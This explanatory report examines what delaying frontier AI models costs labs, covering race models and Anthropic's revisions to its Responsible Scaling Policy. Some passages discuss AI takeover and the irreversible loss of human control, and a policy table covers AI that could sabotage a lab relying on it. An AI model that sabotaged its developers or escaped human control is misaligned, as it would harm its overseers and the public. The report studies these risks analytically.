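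OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $20.92 billion on its operations, or $60.4 billion after all other charges, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

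Press reports on the third quarter give OpenAI's operating loss but not its cash burn, so outsiders cannot work out how long the company could last without new funding. The two can differ because an operating loss can include costs that the company did not pay in cash during the period, and it leaves out cash spent on things like data centres. If they were equal, OpenAI would have burned about $3.6 billion a month, and the hypothetical delay would cost, in total, little more than one month's burn.

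OpenAI needs investors to cover its losses, so worse funding terms would hurt it more than they would hurt Anthropic. It also gave investors a reason for doubt in October, when, Landymore writes, it reported revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Heavy losses make holding back a model harder, but OpenAI still paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, while it was losing more than $3 billion a month.

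### How long a lead lasts

The hypothetical lab lost customers because a rival launched while it waited. How likely this is depends on how far ahead the lab is, and leads in AI are short. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models, which their developers control.

If a lab finishes a model as good as the best on the market but waits three months to launch it, its customers may be able to download a similar model by then. Open models push prices down because any company with enough chips can run them and sell access. Customers already use open models. Sacra points out that Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

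The shorter a lab's lead, the larger the share of a new model's value it loses to a delay. Suppose the hypothetical model earns its extra $0.5 billion a month only while no other model matches it. A three-month delay would then lose the lab $1.5 billion, which is everything extra it would earn from a three-month lead but half of the $3 billion it would earn from a six-month lead.

Open-weight models are not a frontier lab's main competition, though. According to Sacra, Anthropic competes most directly with OpenAI, and either company can lose its lead over the other with the next release. But a lab that is holding back a model may be further ahead than people can tell from its public models.

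A lab that falls behind still keeps some of its customers. A bank that has spent months connecting its systems to Claude may stay even if another model scores slightly higher.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety decisions

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that caution could cost them money. It tests each model before release for abilities that would help cyberattackers, and depending on the results may delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Anthropic also told investors that it supports industry-wide rules that could "affect how and when we develop or release new models" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*), and acknowledged that its political work could slow its growth relative to competitors.

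In the November amendment, Anthropic warned more specifically that it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, Rijo reports. On 10 November it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected of future models. This matters to investors because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay cover models that coincide with such an acceleration.

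These warnings are weak evidence of how much safety decisions will cost. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in an S-1 because shareholders can sue over one that was left out, and Anthropic did not estimate how likely a delay was or how much it would cost. Mowshowitz read the whole filing and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that the company described using AI to speed up its research as essential to keeping up with rivals. An investor could reasonably conclude that long delays were unlikely.

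According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, which Anthropic would lose if it caught and removed them all. Some of these customers probably broke commercial rules that have little to do with safety, so enforcing the safety rules alone would cost less.

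Releasing a dangerous model can cost money too. Anthropic warned that a safety incident could badly damage its business and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also expects some customers to hesitate because of its dispute with the Pentagon. If an incident would cost a lab $100 billion, the hypothetical $3.9 billion delay would break even if it cut the chance of that incident by 3.9 percentage points. But a lab can't lose more than it is worth, so this calculation leaves out much of the harm a catastrophe would do to others.

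### What shareholders can do

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a voting structure that gives ordinary shareholders little formal power over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining board seats. The founders could therefore outvote the outside shareholders even if all of them voted to release a delayed model. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Another class, held mainly by Anthropic's business partners, has almost no voting rights.

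Anthropic's directors would also have a better legal basis for accepting a loss than those of an ordinary company, who can find it hard to turn down money for the public's sake. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter, arguing that its directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner.

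Nothing in this arrangement forces the founders to delay a model, however, and the votes that would protect them if they did would also protect them if they rushed one out. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shareholders who wanted more caution would struggle as well. Sharma writes that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. In a company worth more than a trillion dollars, that much voting power would cost at least tens of billions of dollars.

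Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer first decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider their own restrictions.

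Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares or declining to buy more. Anthropic did not need their money in late 2026, but it may well need it when the larger compute payments begin. A falling share price would also make its employees poorer, and they might press for a release much more effectively than an outside shareholder such as a pension fund.

Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, a board should ask its finance chief to estimate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay, and which bills would continue. Based on its September 2026 figures, Anthropic would easily have enough cash for such a delay. Its forecasts and its employees' pay would be harder to protect, because a delay could reduce sales and the share price at the same time.

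## Why does competition make labs go faster than they would together choose?

A lab that delays an AI system bears the losses from the delay alone, but every lab benefits if the delay prevents a catastrophe. Each lab therefore has less reason to slow down than the labs have as a group. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this mathematically to find out how large the difference is and what it depends on. They have almost no data on real labs, so their models are better for checking the logic than for predicting what will happen.

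### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the race in its simplest form. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one counts. The race depends on four quantities:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety (s) is the probability that a team's AI will work without causing a disaster. Each team chooses its own, from 0 to 1.
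- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Only the winner's safety affects the outcome. A careful team that loses to a careless one has protected nobody.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second-best by Δ. The second team can still win if it cuts its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team values that result at 1 − e. The second team will leave the leader alone only if losing is worth at least as much as winning:

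s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, where s is its safety level, Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between labs. If its lead is larger than e, it chooses complete safety. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead grows to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

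A lead gives a lab time to work on safety without being overtaken, and a close race leaves less of that time. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead follows the same logic.

Lower enmity also allows more safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this formula to study an agreement under which the winner donates part of its profits to good causes. If the winner had to give away half, and every team valued the donations as much as its own profits, an enmity of 1 would in effect fall to 0.5. A leader with the same 0.2 lead could then double its safety to 0.4.

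### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. These teams all choose the same safety level s, so each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth es. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won without it. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

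Adding teams reduces safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose gains little from making its own AI safe. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the latter meaning that a team's capability can matter up to twice as much as its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
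|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These races become more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. The rumours about Claude that reportedly hurried OpenAI in 2022 may have had a similar effect.

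There are exceptions. When enmity is low and precautions matter a lot, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, adding teams can reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

The result about knowledge also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled two states competing for a dangerous military technology and added luck, so that a state slightly behind still has a good chance. In their model, states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small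 leads nearly decide the race. Whether labs should tell each other about their progress therefore depends partly on how much a small lead improves a lab's chance of winning.

### The price of one more month

Labs mostly choose how fast to go rather than a safety level between 0 and 1. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses that choice in months of delay.

Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

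Three identical labs each spend 50% of their compute on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. A lab can slow down by moving compute from capability research to customers. It then reaches the end later, after more months of safety research.

If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, which Gan sets at three times B, for leading the market. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize. A lab that arrives a year before both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrive at the same time.

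Gan measures danger as hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A small cut in hazard raises the chance of survival by about the same proportion. For example, a cut of 0.01 raises a 25% chance of survival by about 1%, to roughly 25.25%. The hurdle is how much hazard must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. Gan calculates this fall by assuming that all the labs wait that month.

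If one lab in a tied race waited, it would receive its payoff a month later. Gan discounts future money at 3% a year, so the delay would cost the lab r, or 0.25% of the payoff's value.

The lab's chance of winning the prize would also drop by about 1.7 percentage points, from 33.3% to 31.7%. The prize is worth 3B, so the lab would lose 0.05B on average. That is 2.5% of its expected payoff of 2B, which is B from its own business plus a one-third chance of the prize. In general, the loss as a share of expected payoff is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly winning the prize depends on arriving early (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of what all the labs together will be worth (0.5).

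Waiting therefore costs the lab 2.75% of its expected payoff, and it will wait only if that raises the chance of survival by at least as much. But each lab causes only a third of the hazard, so its delay achieves a third of what a delay by all three would. A month's delay by all three would have to cut the hazard by three times 2.75% before any one of them chose to wait:

Racing hurdle = N × [r + κ(N − 1)π/N] = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

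Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together. Nobody's odds of winning change, and the labs count the whole fall in hazard instead of a third of it. The only remaining cost is the later payoff:

Common-rule hurdle = r = 0.25% a month

To accept a delay, racing labs require a gain in the chance of survival 33 times as large as they would under a common rule. If the labs had a 25% chance of survival, they would accept a month's delay under a common rule if it raised that chance to 25.06%. Racing labs would accept the same delay only if it raised the chance to about 27%.

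| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this table maximises the labs' own total payoff and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Even three entirely selfish labs would take almost four times as long if they could decide together.

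A lab that spends 0.06% of its compute on capability research can still make some progress, because compute doubles every six months in this scenario and the lab ends with nearly 3,000 times as much as it started with. The last row of the table may be more realistic. Gan's companion paper cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one halted, which would limit how long a delay a national rule could impose. The rule in that row still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

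The racing hurdle is so high because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it causes and a head start helps it win the prize. Without the advantage of arriving early, the labs would spend 0.33% of compute on capability research, and the risk would be 12%. If they competed for the prize but counted all the hazard they caused, they would spend 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. When both factors apply, they spend 50%, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs three times as much danger to offset any gain from speed.

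Racing also reduces the benefit of better safety research. Gan considers what would happen if each month of safety research were 25% more productive. If the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then has one lab hold back whatever the others do, while its two rivals choose their best response.

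| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In the last row, one lab nearly stops, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is a large improvement, but only 27% of the improvement a common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the restrained lab no longer adding much danger itself. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk under Gan's formula would still have fallen to about 61%.

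The rivals slow down because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But Gan shows that rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of labs. With three labs, the threshold is three times B, which is the prize Gan set, so the rivals would not react to a slight slowdown at all. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up. With four labs, they would slow down only if the prize were more than eight times B.

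Gan doesn't report how much a lab loses by holding back, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. When all three labs race, each can expect a payoff of about 0.48B, because a catastrophe will probably leave it with nothing. A lab that cuts its research to 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a one in 80 chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, to 0.38B, while each rival's more than doubles, to 1.02B. Under a common rule, all three could expect about 1.59B.

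The lab loses much less with milder restraint. If it cuts its research to 10% instead, its expected payoff falls by only a percent or two, because the lower risk of catastrophe nearly makes up for its worse odds of winning. Each rival gains about 40%. In this model, then, a lab can hold back alone without ruinous losses, but most of the benefit goes to its competitors. Real labs could lose more, since they have investors to satisfy and compute bills to pay, which the model leaves out.

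The labs could all promise to follow the common pace, but without enforcement each would gain by breaking the promise. For the same reason, Gan expects labs to race as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety audits but doesn't limit their speed. Apart from a common rule, the only arrangement Gan finds that removes the incentive to race is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately.

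### More competitors

Gan finds that adding labs makes the race more dangerous, even though a market with more labs is usually better for customers. With each additional lab, any one lab causes a smaller share of the total hazard, so it takes a smaller share into account. Each lab also has one more rival to win the prize from.

| Number of racing labs | Racing hurdle per month | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
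|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

With four labs, research reaches the highest level Gan allows, since the other 5% of compute goes to safety.

These figures are based on the assumption that the total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. It might be more natural to assume that each new lab adds its own danger. Gan also tests this assumption and finds that each lab may then slow down a little once there are more than three labs. The total risk still rises with every lab added, up to the five that Gan tested.

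In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

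They also found that above a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that does it, yet the firms continue to race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain how the head of a lab can sincerely warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible.

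Whether extra resources make firms safer also depends on the critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, they put enough of the extra into safety to reduce the risk. Above that number, the risk rises. Limiting every lab's compute could therefore increase the risk in a market with few competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by one firm. They find that if a firm credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, ignore the restraint or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Both results require rivals to know about the commitment and believe it, so neither applies to Anthropic's 2022 delay, which was not announced.

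### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75% risk, the 18 months and the division of compute are judgments or illustrative choices, not estimates from data. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes three labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The model is therefore no evidence that labs really do race, because Gan assumed a speed and worked out how valuable a head start would have to be to explain it.

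The 75% risk is also much higher than most estimates. Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Racing hurdle compared with common-rule hurdle | 33 times | 6.9 times |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
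| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 3.8% |

The labs still race far faster than they would choose together, but a common rule now prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Gan gives no result for one lab's restraint in this case. If one lab slowed to 0.72% and its rivals stayed at 50%, the risk under the formula would be about 18.5%, a reduction roughly 30% as large as the common rule's.

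In the 25% case, a head start also has to matter much less to explain the same speed. A year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the 75% case. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would spend more than 50% on capability research even if arriving early gave no advantage, because they discount the future and each counts only a third of the hazard. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 5–10%. Those surveys did not ask about an 18-month race at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average future. But if the danger is that low, the prize explains less of the labs' speed.

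At a 5% risk, one more month at the racing pace would cut the hazard by 0.31%, slightly more than the 0.25% a common rule requires, so the labs would still want to go a little slower together. By the same arithmetic, if the risk were below about 4%, they would see no reason to slow down.

The labs race much faster when the prize is larger. If the prize is worth only as much as a lab's ordinary business, instead of three times as much, they spend 8.4% of their compute on capability research and the risk is 49%. If it is worth nine times as much, they spend 95% and the risk is 81%. Under a common rule, the risk is about 6% in both cases. In Gan's scenario that takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the common rule also lowers the risk, from 75% to about 4%. The direction of the result is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

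Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share at the start and keeps it for the whole period, an assumption that is harder to test by changing a number. A real lab could slow down when its tests look alarming, or speed up when a rival does. Being able to adjust could make restraint easier, because each lab could threaten to resume racing if the others did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that two firms able to respond in this way may hold back without any rule if the danger is high enough.

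Gan also leaves sales revenue out of the labs' payoff, which could bias the results in either direction. A lab that slows its research can use the spare compute to serve more customers, so counting revenue would make slowing down more attractive. But the lab also earns less while it waits for a better product, and it may need that money to pay for compute. For a lab losing as much money as OpenAI, the second effect could easily be larger.

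### When competition does not cause a harmful race

Going fast is not always a mistake for the developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated a population of developers who copy whatever strategy earns the most. Each developer can take precautions, or skip them and work s times as fast with a probability p of losing everything.

In a short race, where the final prize matters much more than any income along the way, developers are better off all taking precautions only if p, the risk of an accident without them, is greater than 1 − 1/s, where s is how many times as fast they can work by ignoring precautions. If they can work 1.5 times as fast, the risk has to be above 33%. At lower risks, they gain more from the extra speed than they lose to accidents.

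Safe behaviour spreads by itself only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% in the same example. This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but they learn to be unsafe. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is useful in this range and could do harm below it. But they count only the developers' own gains and losses, so their lower limit would be too high for a disaster that also hurts the public.

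In a long race, developers' gains come mainly from what they earn along the way, and safe developers usually do better if accidents or the detection of unsafe work are likely enough. Labs that expect to reach a decisive breakthrough soon should therefore be more tempted to cut corners than labs that expect decades of ordinary competition.

Competition can even make firms wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can release a product now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Releasing first wins more of the market, but it shows both firms whether the technology is safe. If private testing works well, the firms would together prefer to wait, yet each may release early for fear of losing the market. If it works poorly and the two products are similar, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk and learn from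 the result. The firms then release fewer products than would maximize their joint profit.

This applies best to products that a company can withdraw if they prove unsafe, such as an early chatbot, and less well to an AI that humans can no longer control.

Choi and colleagues also describe a race that starts only because the firms expect one. Each firm would wait if it were sure the other would wait, but releases its product if it thinks the other is about to release. Better private testing would not necessarily prevent this, since both firms may already know waiting is safer. They would need a way to assure each other that neither will release first.

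## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause in 2026?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. The old policy committed the company to stop training a model, or delay its release, if it could not make the model safe enough. The new one requires a delay only in a few situations that depend on competitors. Anthropic's official explanation was that tests of dangerous abilities were hard to interpret, governments had done little, and no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME more bluntly that competitors were not holding back.

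### The promise from 2023 to 2025

The first RSP, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if it could build them faster than it could meet their safety requirements. Mowshowitz quotes this promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, taking it from an old online argument in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger cited it to correct a critic. Anthropic had not yet worked out the requirements for the most dangerous models, but according to Hubinger, it had committed to setting the conditions for the next pause by the time it reached ASL-3.

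Williams and Freund note that even this first promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made this exception much wider. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

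Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more freedom in testing. The company had previously set some tests in advance and required a fixed sixfold margin between a model and the next threshold. Under the new version, it only had to make a convincing case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said that good tests changed too often to set in advance, and that nobody yet knew exactly how large the margin should be.

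Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that people were more likely to misuse a model by tricking it past its safeguards.

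That same month, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post written around the model's release, shows that outsiders then understood the policy to mean Anthropic would hold back a model that was too risky until it had fixed the problem.

The central promise remained in place through all these changes. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

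### What replaced the promise

For each of four dangerous abilities, Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier lab should do.

| Ability of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all labs |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
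| Helps better-funded teams make new weapons that could be far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on the threat | Show the same for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Could sabotage a lab that relies on it | Report on the AI's abilities and behaviour and on how the lab monitors it | Show that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
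| Automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Research better security, log all critical development work, and test models and safeguards more thoroughly | Show that top-tier states, the lab's own staff and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The two columns differ most for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that labs protect such models to roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for defending against theft by states. The old RSP treated this as a future requirement for Anthropic itself. The company now says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

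Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic changed the starting point for its future safeguards. It didn't weaken the ones it already had. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to keep up the pressure inside the company. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. Anthropic reported success in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of outsiders' findings. A public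 goal can evidently get work done, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why the benefits justify the danger. If Anthropic believes the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

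Anthropic could therefore report that the risk was unacceptable and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund expect this to cause less of an outcry than breaking a promise to pause. But they welcome the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them. They also write that no other frontier lab explains its decisions in such a structured way.

### When Anthropic would still delay

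An appendix on competitors contains the remaining promises to delay. It covers three situations:

- Anthropic is ahead. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to matching its "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a "significant lead", which it does not define.
- All its competitors are careful. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make the same argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
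- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt it for about the same effort or less, it will try hard to match it, but it need not delay. This is the only one of the three that also covers less capable models.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January and needs nine months to show the model is safe. Its closest rival will finish a similar model in July. In January Anthropic is clearly ahead, so it must wait. By April the rival is three months away, and Anthropic decides its lead is no longer significant. It still has six months of safety work to do, but whether it must keep waiting depends on the other labs.

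| What Anthropic knows in April | Must it keep waiting? |
|---|---|
| It has one serious rival, which can show that its model is safe | Yes, until Anthropic is at least as safe |
| It has two serious rivals, and only one can show this | No |
| It has two serious rivals, both probably safe, but one shares too little evidence | No |
| No rival can show this, but one has a better safeguard that is cheap to copy | No, but it must try to match the safeguard |

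One careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, so the promise weakens as more labs reach the frontier. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of proving its safety, the chance of all of them doing so would be 64% with two rivals and 33% with five.

The promise for when Anthropic is ahead may not apply often either. In late 2026, even the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones. If Anthropic considered three months too short to be significant, the promise would apply only if it had a much longer lead than any lab's public models showed at the time.

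Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees these conditions mainly as a way to signal Anthropic's intentions. He argues that a lab knows little about its rivals' safeguards, so a stricter promise could force it into an expensive pause that helped nobody. The same lack of information means that Anthropic will usually have to guess whether its own conditions apply.

### Changes since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and described this as mostly a clarification. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

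In May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team make them. Now it must be able to replace the rare experts whose skills the team would otherwise need, which seems harder to reach. Anthropic said it wanted to describe the danger more accurately.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It redefined the threshold for automated research, which also determines whether a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automation is probably the cause and progress is likely to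 accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally made training nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective in a year. Anthropic would not count steady or slowing progress toward the threshold, even if it was much faster than it would have been without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and that steady progress might continue at the same pace.

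Anthropic decided in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

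Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, which is the most demanding in its policy. It probably does not have to delay anything. The policy contains two promises to delay. One applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, and OpenAI is too close for that. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor close to building one is safe. However, if Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report covering models that meet the threshold, it must send the report to an outside reviewer.

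### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its test results to persuade governments and other labs to act as well. But in its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. It added safeguards anyway, but its case for making others do so was weak. According to Karnofsky, nine months after Anthropic switched on ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

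When tests were ambiguous, Anthropic also had an incentive to convince itself that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because it might have to pause if the model had. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the justifications for the rewrite.

Governments had also disappointed Anthropic, which wrote that they had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth, and that federal discussions of AI safety in the United States had yet to get far. It credited California, New York and the European Union with requiring labs to publish safety frameworks. But such laws let each lab decide most of what its framework contains, so they don't make all the labs pause at the same point.

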